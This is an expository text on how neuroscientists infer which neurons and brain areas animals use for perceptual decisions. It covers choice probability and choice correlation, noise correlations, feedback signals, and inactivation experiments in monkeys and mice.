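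Choice probability is the chance that a neuron's spike count on a random trial where the monkey chose the neuron's preferred direction is higher than its count on a random trial where the monkey chose the opposite direction. Suppose a neuron fired 12, 15 and 18 times when the monkey chose the preferred direction, and 10, 13 and 16 times when it chose the opposite one. The count from the preferred choice is higher in six of the nine possible pairs, so the choice probability is 0.67. A neuron unrelated to the choice has a value of 0.5, and one that predicts it perfectly has a value of 1.

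The average choice probability in MT was about 0.55, and neurons fired about 7 per cent more when the monkey chose their preferred direction. Britten and colleagues estimate that measuring an effect this small in one neuron takes roughly 100 trials of each choice. Only about a quarter of their neurons had values significantly different from 0.5, but 84 per cent of those values were above 0.5.

Some of the relationship could have come from the stimulus. The dots were random, so on some trials slightly more of them drifted in the neuron's preferred direction, which would raise both the neuron's firing and the chance of that answer. But choice probability stayed about the same when the researchers showed the same dots on every trial. This control is harder for touch, because an animal can touch an object differently each time. Britten and colleagues cite Sinclair and Burton, who concluded that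 such differences were the main cause of the correlation in their touch experiment.

Choice probability also depended on the task. It fell slightly below 0.5 when the dots lay outside the neuron's receptive field. It was also lower when the monkey had to judge motion roughly at right angles to the neuron's preferred direction. The neuron carries little information about such motion. Neurons that were more sensitive to weak motion had higher choice probabilities, though only in two of the four monkeys. Britten and colleagues concluded that the monkeys were using signals from MT, and that the decision must depend on many neurons, since each member of a very small group would predict the choice much better than these neurons did.

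### Neurons that predict choices without contributing

Theorists usually work with choice correlation, C, the correlation between a neuron's response and the animal's estimate of the stimulus, ŝ, with the stimulus fixed. The experimenter can't observe ŝ in a two-choice task. But if the animal chooses by comparing ŝ with a cut-off and gives both answers equally often, the two measures have a simple relationship, which Chicharro, Panzeri and Haefner (2021), in *Stimulus-dependent relationships between behavioral choice and sensory neural responses*, write as

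choice probability ≈ 0.5 + (√2/π) C

The constant is about 0.45, so the average choice probability of 0.55 in MT corresponds to a choice correlation of about 0.11. When the stimulus favours one answer, the same choice correlation gives a choice probability further from 0.5. The distance from 0.5 is about 22 per cent larger if the animal gives that answer on 90 per cent of trials. Britten and colleagues had found no effect of motion strength on choice probability, but Chicharro and colleagues reanalysed the same recordings with a more sensitive method and found preliminary evidence of one.

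If the readout is a weighted sum, ŝ = w·r, the covariance between neuron k and the estimate adds up the neuron's covariances with all the neurons in the sum, each multiplied by its weight. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

C_k = (Σw)_k / (σ_k √(wᵀΣw))

where σ_k is the standard deviation of neuron k. The weight of neuron k is only one of many terms in (Σw)_k, and in a large population with correlated noise it hardly matters.

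Suppose the brain sums the responses of 100 neurons with equal weights of 1, and each neuron has a variance of 1 and a noise correlation of 0.2 with every other. For each neuron, (Σw)_k is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8. The sum has a variance of 100 × 20.8 = 2,080 and a standard deviation of 45.6, so each neuron has a choice correlation of 20.8/45.6 = 0.456. Another neuron has the same variance and the same correlation with each of the 100, but the brain does not read it. Its (Σw)_k is 100 × 0.2 = 20, and its choice correlation is 0.439. With 200 trials, the standard error of such a correlation is about 0.06, more than three times the difference between the neurons the brain reads and the one it does not.

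A neuron can also contribute without predicting the choice at all. The two neurons in the opening example each had a standard deviation of 2 and a noise correlation of 0.8, and only neuron 1 responded to the change of stimulus. Three ways of reading them give very different choice correlations:

| Weights of neurons 1 and 2 | Threshold | Choice correlation of neuron 1 | Choice correlation of neuron 2 |
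|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and −0.4 (the best readout) | 0.6° | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0 | 1.0° | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.9° | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Neuron 2 has a choice correlation of zero when the best readout uses it to subtract noise, and 0.80 when the readout ignores it. An experimenter who took choice correlation as a measure of contribution would wrongly conclude that neuron 2 contributes only in the second case. The readout with the worst threshold gives neuron 2 its highest choice correlation, because none of the shared noise cancels.

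Anthony Parker and William Newsome had proposed a weaker principle, that fluctuations in some set of the candidate neurons should predict the animal's judgements. Parker (2013), in *A micro-pool model for decision-related signals in visual cortical areas*, calls this a minimal requirement rather than proof of a role in perception. The requirement is reasonable for a whole set of neurons, but it would exclude neuron 2 if applied cell by cell. Even for a whole area, the absence of a measurable effect is weak evidence that the brain doesn't use that area. In the monkey touch system, choice-related activity first appears in the secondary somatosensory area, according to *Coexistence of state, choice, and sensory integration coding in barrel cortex LII/III* (2024). Yet the thresholds of Luna and colleagues' monkeys suggested that the animals relied on spike counts in the primary area.

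### How many neurons the monkeys used

If MT neurons were independent, the average choice probability would show how many of them the monkeys used. With equal weights, N independent neurons each have a choice correlation of 1/√N, so a choice correlation of 0.11 would imply about 80 neurons. But Parker cites measured noise correlations of 0.15 to 0.18 between MT neurons during this task. In a single pool of equally weighted neurons, noise correlations that high would keep every neuron's choice correlation at about 0.4 or more, however large the pool.

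This conflict largely disappears if the monkey compares two opposing pools, one for each direction. Noise that affects both pools cancels in the comparison. For large pools of equal size, each neuron's choice correlation is close to

√((ρ_within − ρ_between) / 2)

where the two correlations are those between neurons in the same pool and in different pools. If they were 0.2 and 0.175, the result would be 0.11, as in MT. Nienborg and Cumming had found in simulations that choice probabilities depend only on this difference, and *Relationship between decoding strategy, choice probabilities and neural correlations* reports a mathematical proof. Since neither correlation alone determines the result, a small error in measuring either of them can greatly change what the experimenter infers about the pools.

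Shadlen, Britten and colleagues (1996), in *A computational analysis of the relationship between neuronal and behavioral responses*, simulated decisions from pooled MT responses. Parker reports that the observed correlations led them to pools of 50 to 100 neurons. He also notes that their model could not produce choice probabilities as high as the 0.67 that Dodd and colleagues found when monkeys judged which way a cylinder made of dots was rotating. Parker proposes that visual experience links neurons into small groups, or micro-pools. When a task depends on some members of a group, the others also predict the choice because of these links. If he is right, an area may contain many choice-related neurons that have little to do with the task.

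### Working back to the weights

Haefner, Gerwinn and colleagues (2013), in *Inferring decoding strategies from choice probabilities in the presence of correlated variability*, showed that an experimenter can in principle recover the weights. Multiplying each choice correlation by the neuron's standard deviation gives a list of numbers proportional to Σw. If Σ is known, multiplying this list by its inverse leaves the weights:

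w ∝ Σ⁻¹ (σ₁C₁, σ₂C₂, …)

For the best readout in the table, the list is (1.2, 0). Multiplying it by Σ⁻¹ gives (0.83, −0.67), and rescaling so that w·f′ = 1 gives weights of 0.5 and −0.4. Accounting for the shared noise therefore gives the second neuron a substantial weight, even though its choice correlation is zero.

This is much harder with real populations. A thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs, and the experimenter has to estimate a covariance for each one. That requires recording the neurons at the same time, which Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues point out is nearly impossible in some areas because of the brain's shape. The covariance matrix must also include any unrecorded neurons that the animal reads, possibly in other areas. Inverting the matrix also magnifies errors, because Σ⁻¹ is very large in directions in which the population varies very little.

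Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues suggest analysing only a few large patterns of noise. They divide the noise into independent patterns, calculate the choice correlations that each would produce under the optimal readout, and find the multipliers that reproduce the measured correlations. If the readout is optimal, every multiplier is 1. The two neurons in the table have a shared pattern, in which they rise and fall together, and an opposing pattern, in which one rises as the other falls. If the brain reads only neuron 1, the multipliers are 1.8 for the shared pattern and 0.2 for the opposing one. An experimenter who could measure only the shared pattern, which contains 90 per cent of the noise variance, would still find that the readout gives it too much influence.

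### What the best readout predicts

A test for optimal weights can avoid Σ altogether. The best weights are w = Σ⁻¹f′/J, and multiplying them by Σ removes the inverse, leaving Σw = f′/J. The standard deviation of the estimate is 1/√J, which is the animal's threshold, ϑ, if the animal uses these weights and adds no noise. Substituting both into the formula for choice correlation gives

C_k = f′_k ϑ / σ_k = ϑ / ϑ_k

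where ϑ_k = σ_k/f′_k is the threshold of neuron k alone. An animal with a threshold of 2° should therefore have a choice correlation of 0.1 with a neuron whose threshold is 20°, and 0.2 with one whose threshold is 10°. The experimenter can record the neurons one at a time. In the table, the prediction gives 0.6/1 = 0.6 for neuron 1 and zero for neuron 2, whose threshold is infinite. Yang and colleagues' test in V1, described earlier, extends this prediction to squares and products of responses.

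Pitkow applied the prediction to monkeys judging their heading, or direction of movement. The vestibular organs of the inner ear provide one cue to heading. Choice correlations were consistent with a nearly optimal readout in the vestibular and cerebellar nuclei, which process vestibular signals below the cortex, and in the dorsal medial superior temporal area (MSTd), a cortical area that also responds to visual motion. The correlations were particularly large in the ventral intraparietal area (VIP), although VIP does not appear to influence the monkeys' behaviour.

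Pitkow attributes measurable choice correlations either to limited information or to a readout that ignores the neurons' correlations. Both explanations assume that the choice signals come from the readout and not from feedback.

MT fits the prediction less well. In Britten and colleagues' 1992 experiments, the typical neuron was about as sensitive as the monkey, so the predicted choice correlation, ϑ/ϑ_k, is close to 1, about nine times the measured value of 0.11. Shadlen and colleagues could reconcile the neurons' sensitivity with their choice correlations by adding substantial noise at the decision stage. The prediction then becomes ϑ_p²/(ϑ_k ϑ), where ϑ_p is the threshold of the best readout before the noise enters, and a choice correlation of 0.11 would require the population to be three times as precise as the monkey. That is possible, but the neurons' thresholds may also be too low,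 since the monkeys may have decided before the two seconds were over.

Comparing choice probabilities between areas is risky for a related reason. Liu and colleagues found higher choice probabilities in subcortical vestibular neurons than in MSTd. According to *Noise and vestibular perception of passive self-motion* (2023), the difference depended largely on how noise was correlated in each area, so it does not show that the subcortical neurons contribute more. Comparing neurons within the subcortical nuclei is more informative. The inner ear's signals are ambiguous between tilting and accelerating, and almost all the neurons with significant choice probabilities responded selectively to movement from place to place. Neurons that responded to gravity and acceleration combined did not predict the monkeys' judgements.

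### Neurons with conflicting preferences

Some neurons in MSTd prefer the same heading whether the monkey sees the motion or feels it. Others, called opposite cells, might prefer leftward heading when the monkey sees it and rightward heading when the monkey feels it. Opposite cells tended to have choice probabilities above 0.5 when monkeys judged heading by feel, but below 0.5 when they judged it by sight. A value below 0.5 means that a cell fired more when the monkey chose the heading the cell did not prefer.

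In *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements* (2014), Gu, Angelaki and DeAngelis tested two explanations by simulating 500 neurons of each type. In one model, the readout ignores opposite cells, which predict the choice only because they share noise with the neurons it uses. In the other, the readout uses opposite cells but always treats their activity as evidence for the heading they prefer when motion is felt rather than seen, so during a visual judgement it takes their activity as evidence for the wrong heading.

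Both models reproduced the choice probabilities, but they require different noise correlations. The model that ignores opposite cells works only if their noise correlations with other neurons follow their vestibular preferences. In recordings from pairs of MSTd neurons, however, noise correlations depended on the similarity of both visual and vestibular tuning. An opposite cell's tuning is similar to a neighbour's for one cue and opposite for the other, so in the simulation the two effects cancelled, and opposite cells had no choice signal unless the readout gave them weight. Gu and colleagues therefore favour selective decoding, in which the brain reads opposite cells by their vestibular preference.

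Their case depends on the real cancellation being nearly complete and on the choice signals coming from the readout. Yu and Gu later found evidence against it by electrically stimulating neurons during visual judgements. Macke and Nienborg (2019), in *Choice (-history) correlations in sensory cortex*, report that stimulating sites with negative choice correlations shifted choices toward the neurons' visual preference, not the vestibular one. Yu and Gu did not test vestibular preferences in that experiment, so these may not have been opposite cells. If they were, a model that fitted both the choices and the noise correlations still had the wrong direction for the readout.

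### Choice signals that come from the decision

All these inferences assume that the neuron influences the choice, but cortical areas also receive signals from later stages. Suppose the brain does not use a neuron to form its estimate, but feedback adds 0.2 times the estimate to the neuron's response, where both the estimate and the neuron's own noise have a standard deviation of 1. The neuron's choice correlation is 0.2/√1.04, or about 0.196, nearly twice the MT average. Chicharro and colleagues' conversion between choice correlation and choice probability also holds for feedback, so one cannot tell from the size of either measure whether the neuron influences the choice or feedback influences the neuron.

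Britten and colleagues used timing to argue against feedback. The difference in firing between the two choices appeared within about 50 milliseconds of the start of the response and then stayed constant, whereas they expected a signal from the decision to build up slowly. They found no difference before the dots appeared, which counts against a bias that changed the neurons' firing before the stimulus. But Parker describes how a bias could strengthen certain neurons' responses once the stimulus arrives. A monkey that expected upward motion might then choose "up" more often and have stronger responses, from the first spikes onwards, in neurons that prefer upward motion.

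Nienborg and Cumming (2009) devised a better test with V2 neurons sensitive to binocular disparity, the small difference between the two eyes' images that indicates depth. As Parker explains, they divided each two-second stimulus into eight periods and varied the disparity slightly from one to the next, so that they could measure when these changes influenced the monkey's choice. If noise in V2 causes the choices, it should matter most when the monkey relies most on the stimulus. The monkeys gave most weight to the early periods, but the choice signal in V2 persisted. Macke and Nienborg conclude that choice signals late in the trial come mainly from feedback. They add that the neurons may still influence the decision earlier in the trial, until the animal commits to it.

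General changes in arousal are less of a problem in this kind of task, because they would together raise or lower the firing of neurons that prefer upward motion and those that prefer downward motion, whereas choice probability depends on a difference between the two groups. Previous choices could in principle cause such a difference, since animals often repeat or avoid their last answer. In a later study of V2, earlier choices helped predict a neuron's firing, but the effect largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for the current choice and the neuron's firing on the previous trial.

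Zaidel and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons*, separated sensory and choice signals in single neurons of MSTd and VIP. They warn that choice probabilities may misrepresent these signals. Suppose a neuron fires five extra spikes whenever the monkey decides it is moving right, whatever the stimulus. A trained monkey usually answers correctly, so the neuron fires more on rightward trials and appears to prefer rightward heading. Its choice probability will then be well above 0.5, as if a rightward sensory neuron were driving the choice, although it carries no sensory signal of its own. Measuring its tuning curve while the monkey has no decision to make would show that it is not tuned to heading.

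### Recent recordings in MT and V1

Levi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sensory and Choice Responses in MT Distinct from Motion Encoding*, controlled which part of the stimulus two monkeys relied on most. Each stimulus was seven 150-millisecond pulses of motion. The early pulses carried most of the evidence in some sessions and the late pulses did in others, so the monkeys learned to weight the pulses differently. If noise in MT were driving the choices, the choice signal should have shifted to the pulses the monkeys relied on most.

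The timing of choice-related activity in MT shifted with the monkeys' strategy, but the activity always came later than the pulses that most influenced the choice. Levi and colleagues trained one decoder on the direction of motion and another on the monkey's choice. They trained the choice decoder only on repetitions of a single stimulus with no net motion, so that it could not pick up differences in the stimulus. The choice signals and the responses to motion lay in different patterns of MT activity, and one of the choice signals appeared after the stimulus had ended but before the eye movement. Levi and colleagues conclude that noise passing forward from MT is not a major source of these signals. This is strong evidence against using choice probability to infer how the brain reads MT. MT may still have a role in judging motion, since the monkeys could use its motion responses even if the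 noise in those responses has little effect.

*Weak evidence for neural correlates of task-switching in macaque V1* (Lange, Gómez-Laberge and colleagues, 2023) found little choice signal of any origin in V1. Two monkeys distinguished either horizontal from vertical patterns or one diagonal from the other, depending on a cue given on each trial. The monkeys changed their strategy with the cue, and many of the recorded neurons distinguished the relevant orientations well. But noise correlations did not change measurably between tasks, and the more sensitive neurons did not consistently have higher choice probabilities.

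Earlier V1 studies disagree in the same way. Lange and colleagues cite two with similar stimuli that found the expected relationship, one that found it reversed in one monkey and absent in the other, and one that found no significant choice signal. Differences in stimuli and training may explain the disagreement. Lange and colleagues suggest that choice signals in early visual areas may develop only in animals with extremely long training, so the signals might reflect that training more than normal vision.

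They also point out that the expected relationship has two explanations. If the brain reads the population optimally, more sensitive neurons should have higher choice correlations. Hierarchical inference, the theory that sensory neurons combine incoming evidence with expectations from higher areas, predicts the same pattern. In this theory, as the brain forms a belief about the stimulus, feedback changes the neurons' activity much as the stimulus would, so it affects the most sensitive neurons most. A population can therefore pass the ϑ/ϑ_k test even if the brain doesn't read it optimally. Pitkow's results are good evidence that choice signals follow sensitivity in the vestibular areas, but weaker evidence about the cause.

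Timing may still separate the two directions of influence. *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* (2024) reports that, in one monkey, choice signals in V2 began early and stayed roughly constant, which fits an early feedforward contribution to the choice, while those in V1 had a time course that suggests feedback. Differences in training cannot explain the contrast, because both sets of signals came from the same animal viewing the same stimuli, but a single monkey is limited evidence.

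People need far less training than monkeys. *Readout and delayed transmission of initial afferent V1 activity in decisions* (2026) measured choice probability with scalp electrodes while people judged contrast. The C1, the first response in visual cortex, covaried with people's choices, and it occurs so early that feedback from a decision has very little time to influence it. A machine-learning decoder did not detect the effect, possibly because the effect occurs only for responses within a certain range of speeds. The C1 sums the activity of many neurons, so it cannot show how the brain weights individual cells.

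### Stimulus information that reaches the choice

The two colour-sensitive neurons described earlier predicted both the stimulus and the choice, although none of their colour information influenced the choice. To detect such cases, Panzeri and colleagues proposed measuring intersection information, the part of the stimulus information in neural activity that the animal uses to choose. It compares the trials on which the activity indicates the wrong stimulus with the trials on which the animal makes an error.

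In a task with two stimuli, a decoder of neural activity might identify the stimulus on 80 per cent of trials, and the animal might also answer correctly on 80 per cent. If the animal is right on 90 per cent of the trials where the decoder is right and 40 per cent of those where the decoder is wrong, its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80 per cent. The decoder and the animal then tend to make errors on the same trials, as they would if the animal used the decoded activity. If the animal is instead right 80 per cent of the time whether or not the decoder is right, its overall accuracy is the same, but there is no sign that it uses the decoded information.

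Even in that case, the decoder's answer matches the animal's on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of trials, because both usually follow the stimulus. An experimenter who decoded choices from all the trials pooled could mistake this agreement for readout. Intersection information avoids this mistake, and unlike choice probability, it applies equally well to patterns across many neurons or to the timing of spikes. But neurons that only carry a copy of the signal the animal uses would also pass this test.

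Experimenters can also look for the choice axis, the weighted sum of activity that best predicts the animal's choices, and compare it with the weighted sum that best predicts the stimulus. Ni and colleagues (2018) did this with recordings from V4 in monkeys detecting a change in a visual pattern. The monkeys' performance improved within a session when they paid attention and over weeks as they practised. Better performance went with weaker noise correlations, and the relationship was the same in both cases. The activity that predicted choices lay along the axis on which the neurons' shared noise was largest.

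If the monkeys read that axis, their readout is poor for any single task, because much of that noise reaches their decisions. Such a readout would explain why attention and practice help by reducing shared noise, since the reduction would barely help a readout that subtracted the noise. Like choice probability, though, the result could arise from feedback, because a decision signal sent back to many V4 neurons would itself be a large shared fluctuation that predicts the choice.

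Valente and colleagues (2021) found noise correlations that seem to help behaviour even though they reduce the information available to a decoder. They analysed calcium imaging from the posterior parietal cortex of mice performing two discrimination tasks. Correlations between neurons and across time lowered the information about the stimulus, but they were stronger when the mice chose correctly than when they made mistakes. The mice's choices depended both on the total stimulus information in the activity and on how consistent that information was, meaning whether different neurons, or different moments, indicated the same stimulus.

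An exaggerated example shows how correlated errors can make a decoder less accurate but a mouse more accurate. Three neurons each indicate the correct one of two stimuli on 70 per cent of trials. If their errors are independent, a decoder that follows the majority is right on 78 per cent of trials. Suppose the mouse follows the neurons only when all three agree, and otherwise guesses. All three are right on 34.3 per cent of trials and wrong on 2.7 per cent. The mouse guesses on the remaining 63 per cent and gets half of those right, so it is right on about 66 per cent of trials overall. If the three neurons instead always make the same errors, the decoder's accuracy falls to 70 per cent because two of the neurons are redundant. The mouse's accuracy rises to 70 per cent because it never has to guess.

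Valente and colleagues estimated that the benefit of consistency in their data at least made up for the lost information. The estimate relies on a model of the readout fitted to the mice's choices, and greater engagement in the task might have produced both stronger correlations and better performance. But if the mice do read parietal cortex in this way, the accuracy of the best decoder is the wrong measure of which activity would serve them best, because removing the correlations would raise that accuracy and make the mice worse at the task.

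## Switching areas off to test whether they are used

Silencing the dorsal medial superior temporal area (MSTd) makes monkeys worse at judging their heading, while silencing the ventral intraparietal area (VIP) has no detectable effect. Yet neurons in VIP predict the monkeys' judgements better than neurons in MSTd do, so the area whose neurons better predict the judgements is not necessarily the one the monkeys rely on more.

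Silencing, or inactivating, an area tests whether behaviour depends on it. A lesion permanently destroys the tissue and may also cut nerve fibres that only pass through it. Muscimol, a drug that activates receptors for the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, silences nearby neurons for hours but spares those fibres. Experimenters can also cool a patch of cortex until its neurons stop firing, then let it warm up again. In chemogenetic inactivation, they use a virus to give neurons an artificial receptor, then inhibit those neurons with a drug that activates it. Optogenetic silencing uses light-sensitive proteins and takes effect within milliseconds.

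How quickly an area is switched off matters because animals can adapt to its loss. An animal that performs a task normally weeks after a lesion can do the task without the area, but it may have relied on the area before the lesion and then relearned the task using the rest of its brain. If a laser silences the area on randomly chosen trials and the animal performs normally on them, slow relearning cannot explain it, although another area may hold the same information.

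### The heading experiments

Gu, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2012), in *Causal Links between Dorsal Medial Superior Temporal Area Neurons and Multisensory Heading*, trained three monkeys to report whether they were moving slightly to the left or right of straight ahead. The monkeys felt a platform move, saw a field of stars that simulated movement, or both. The researchers injected muscimol at two sites in each hemisphere, using a tube with an electrode inside so they could check that neurons had stopped firing before testing. Thresholds roughly tripled when the monkeys judged by sight, and rose by 11 per cent straight after the injections and 19 per cent twelve hours later when they judged by feel. Performance was back to normal after 36 hours, and injections of salt water did not raise thresholds.

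A single injection in one hemisphere had no significant effect, so a less thorough experiment would have missed MSTd's contribution.

Gu and colleagues concluded from the difference between sight and feel that areas other than MSTd also contribute. In a simulation where MSTd was the only source of heading information, removing some of its neurons raised all the thresholds by the same proportion. Adding a second area with stronger vestibular signals reproduced the monkeys' results.

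Chen, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Evidence for a Causal Contribution of Macaque Vestibular, But Not Intraparietal, Cortex*, identified the parietoinsular vestibular cortex (PIVC) as a good candidate for an area the brain uses to judge self-motion by feel. According to the review *Cortical Mechanisms of Multisensory Linear Self-motion Perception* (2022), silencing PIVC strongly impaired these judgements, whereas silencing the ventral intraparietal area (VIP) had no significant effect on judgements by either sight or feel.

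This VIP experiment used different monkeys from the ones whose VIP neurons had predicted choices so well. To check whether differences between animals explained the conflict, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues injected muscimol in another monkey, at VIP sites where neurons had high choice correlations, and got a similar result. VIP may still matter under other conditions. *Parietal Area VIP Causally Influences Heading Perception during Pursuit Eye Movements* (Zhang and Britten, 2011) reports that electrically stimulating VIP influenced heading perception while monkeys followed a moving target with their eyes, whereas the monkeys in the inactivation experiments kept their eyes still.

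### Two readouts that fit the same data

Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues asked how the brain would have to weight the two areas to produce these results. They treat the monkey's estimate of its heading as a combination of one estimate from MSTd (M) and one from VIP (V):

ŝ = a_M ŝ_M + a_V ŝ_V, with a_M + a_V = 1

Choice correlations help constrain the weights. Let β be the measured choice correlation as a multiple of ϑ/ϑ_k, the value expected from an optimal readout. For judgements by feel, β was 1.1 in MSTd, which is consistent with 1, but 2.4 in VIP. Simple feedback from the decision can't explain the high value in VIP, because it would pull β towards 1.

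Inactivation provides the other constraint. With VIP silent, the monkey has only MSTd's estimate, so the square of its threshold, ϑ₋V², is the variance of that estimate. Likewise, ϑ₋M² is the variance of VIP's estimate. If the two areas have independent noise, then

a_M / a_V = (β_M / β_V) × (ϑ₋M² / ϑ₋V²)

Suppose the threshold is 4° without MSTd and 2° without VIP. If β is the same in both areas, MSTd has four times the weight of VIP. If β is twice as high in VIP, MSTd has only twice the weight.

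The calculation changes if the areas share noise. The researchers had no measurements of noise shared between MSTd and VIP, so they tried two models of it. The two models led to opposite conclusions about VIP.

In the first model, information keeps growing as the population grows. The researchers based the noise within each area on recordings from pairs of neurons. They also assumed that the brain reads only the largest pattern of noise in each area, because a better readout would make choice correlations too small to measure. The estimate from MSTd then has a variance of 15 and the estimate from VIP a variance of 45, so the best readout would give MSTd about three times the weight of VIP. The choice correlations instead imply weights of about 0.44 for MSTd and 0.56 for VIP. The combined estimate has a variance of

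0.44² × 15 + 0.56² × 45 ≈ 17

while MSTd alone has a variance of 15. Silencing VIP therefore hardly changes the threshold, even though the brain was giving VIP more than half the weight. The monkey loses some information, but it also loses a noisy signal that it was trusting too much.

In the second model, the neurons have information-limiting noise, some of it common to both areas. The fitted variances are 5 for MSTd and 38 for VIP, with a covariance of 10, and MSTd has about 14 times the weight of VIP. Silencing VIP makes little difference because the brain hardly uses it, and VIP neurons predict choices because they share noise with MSTd. If the brain ignored VIP completely, β in VIP would be 10/5 = 2, close to the measured 2.4. The best readout would give VIP a small negative weight to subtract the shared noise, like neuron 2 in the opening example, but this would lower the threshold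 only from 2.2° to 1.98°.

Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues think the second model is much more likely, because in the first the brain would waste more than 99 per cent of the information in 1,000 neurons. They also point out that trained monkeys usually stop improving within a few weeks, which would be odd if they had so much left to gain. Stringer and colleagues' recordings weaken the argument from waste, because mouse V1 contained far more precise information than mice seem to use. A better reason to doubt the first model is that the brain would have to overweight VIP, by coincidence, just enough for the benefit and harm of removing it to cancel out.

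Silencing VIP gradually would distinguish between the two models. In the first, reducing VIP's contribution to about a quarter of its normal size would bring the weights close to their best ratio, and the monkey's threshold should fall by nearly a fifth before rising again. In the second, the threshold should barely change. Experimenters could also record from MSTd while VIP is silent, when choice correlations in MSTd should more than double under the first model and stay about the same under the second.

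However, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues acknowledge that both models predict a larger impairment from silencing MSTd than experiments have found. For judgements by feel, the second model's variance of 38 for VIP implies a threshold of about 6.2° without MSTd, nearly three times the normal one, whereas Gu and colleagues measured a rise of less than 20 per cent. The muscimol may have missed part of MSTd, or a third area, such as PIVC, may contribute. If PIVC does contribute, weights from a two-area model can't be taken literally. But the models still show that silencing an area can have no effect either because the brain ignores it or because the brain gives it too much weight.

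### Parietal cortex and compensation

Results from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), close to VIP, conflict in a similar way. While a monkey watches moving dots and decides where to look, the firing of many LIP neurons gradually rises or falls in a way that predicts the choice, as if they were adding up the evidence. Yet Katz and colleagues (2016) found that silencing MT impaired monkeys' judgements of motion, while silencing LIP had no measurable effect on them. Silencing LIP does affect choices in other tasks. When monkeys are free to look at either of two targets, silencing LIP in one hemisphere makes them choose the target on the opposite side less often.

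Rats show the same contrast. In Erlich, Brunton and colleagues (2015), *Distinct effects of prefrontal and parietal cortex inactivations*, rats heard clicks from both sides and had to choose the side with more. Neurons in both the posterior parietal cortex and a frontal area, the frontal orienting fields, follow the accumulating evidence. Silencing the frontal area substantially impaired performance. According to a model of the decision process, the impairment was in the accumulator's output, not the accumulation itself. Silencing the parietal area had little effect on these decisions but did affect free choices. The brain must accumulate the clicks somewhere, and *Causal contribution and dynamical encoding in the striatum during evidence accumulation* reports that rats need the front of the dorsal striatum, a structure beneath the cortex, to perform the task normally.

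But parietal cortex may contribute to these decisions without being necessary. Zhou and Freedman (2019) found that silencing LIP impaired monkeys' visual decisions, particularly when the stimulus, rather than a target for the eye movement, was in the affected half of the visual field. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (*Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, 2022) suspected that other neurons had made up for the loss in the earlier experiments. They mapped LIP in four monkeys, silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue as the earlier studies, and tracked the monkeys' choices from the first trial. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first.

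In the first 100 trials after the first inactivation, all four monkeys chose the target opposite the silenced hemisphere less often than before. The bias faded and had almost disappeared by trial 500. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it was also weaker in later sessions. An analysis that averages over a whole session could easily miss such an effect. If the bias changes 20 per cent of choices in the first 200 trials and none in the next 800, the average change is only 4 per cent.

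The neurons in LIP stayed silent throughout each session, so the drug had not worn off. When the researchers offered a treat on each side at the end, two of the monkeys still preferred the one on the unaffected side. So the monkeys had recovered on the trained task but not in general. Jeurissen and colleagues can't say whether the compensation came from the rest of LIP, LIP in the other hemisphere or a different area.

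This is good evidence that LIP influences choices, but weaker evidence that it supplies information about motion. The inactivation mainly made monkeys avoid one side and inconsistently affected their sensitivity to the stimulus. The same could happen if the monkeys paid less attention to that side or lost interest in its target. Jeurissen and colleagues reply that LIP in the intact hemisphere represents the evidence for both choices, so silencing one side should mainly cause a bias. Silencing LIP in both hemispheres at once would better test whether monkeys need it to judge the motion.

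### Training can change which area matters

Training can change whether a task depends on a particular brain area. Chowdhury and DeAngelis (2008) trained monkeys to judge whether dots were nearer or further than a reference point. Silencing MT severely impaired these coarse depth judgements. After the monkeys had learned to make fine judgements of relative depth, silencing MT no longer impaired the coarse ones. The depth tuning of MT neurons had not changed, so the training had probably changed which neurons the rest of the brain relied on for the coarse judgements.

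Liu and Pack (2017) found a similar change for motion, which MT neurons represent very well. Depending on the monkeys' recent training, silencing MT either severely impaired motion judgements or had little detectable effect. Their analysis suggests that training can change whether these judgements rely on MT or on earlier visual areas.

A decoder fitted to MT activity could perform equally well before and after such training, so its accuracy would not show that the monkey had switched to other neurons. Two laboratories that silence the same area during the same task may also get different results because one laboratory's monkeys had previously learned something else.

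### Decodable almost everywhere, necessary in fewer places

*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, a 2025 study by the International Brain Laboratory, covers nearly the whole mouse brain. Mice saw a striped patch on the left or right and turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere, and responses to reward were also widespread. Information about the stimulus was more restricted at first. It appeared briefly in the classical visual areas, then spread to parts of the midbrain and hindbrain.

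Zatka-Haas and colleagues (2021) combined recording with optogenetic silencing in a similar task, in which mice compared the contrast of patterns on the left and right. They also found activity related to movement across the whole upper surface of the cortex. But silencing biased the mice's choices only in visual cortex and secondary motor cortex, the two regions with clear information about the stimulus. The effect of silencing a site was proportional to how strongly that site encoded the stimulus, and was greatest around the time the stimulus was easiest to decode.

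So decoding the stimulus from an area was a good guide to whether the area was necessary, but decoding the movement was a poor one. One reason may be that the brain sends information about a movement to many areas once it has chosen it, while information about the stimulus has to travel from the eyes to wherever the decision takes place. But Zatka-Haas and colleagues silenced only one small part of the cortex's surface at a time, so they could not test deeper structures or detect areas that can compensate for one another.

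Other tasks seem to depend on more of the cortex. In *Multiple timescales of sensory-evidence accumulation across the dorsal cortex*, mice had to judge whether there were more towers on their left or right. Silencing different areas, ranging from V1 to primary motor cortex, reduced the influence of evidence from different periods of the trial. Remembering and adding up evidence may require areas that an immediate comparison does not.

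Information can be decodable even at a site whose neurons have stopped sending signals. Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, silenced the neurons around their electrodes in MT or V4 with muscimol, which impaired monkeys' judgements of motion or form. The electrodes could still measure the local field potential, a voltage that reflects the combined activity of many cells, including the input they receive. A linear decoder using the high-frequency part of this signal in V4 identified the stimulus with 63 per cent accuracy before the injections and 62 per cent after, although the silenced neurons could not have passed that information on. In MT, accuracy went from 57 to 52 per cent, a change that was not statistically significant but left accuracy close to chance.

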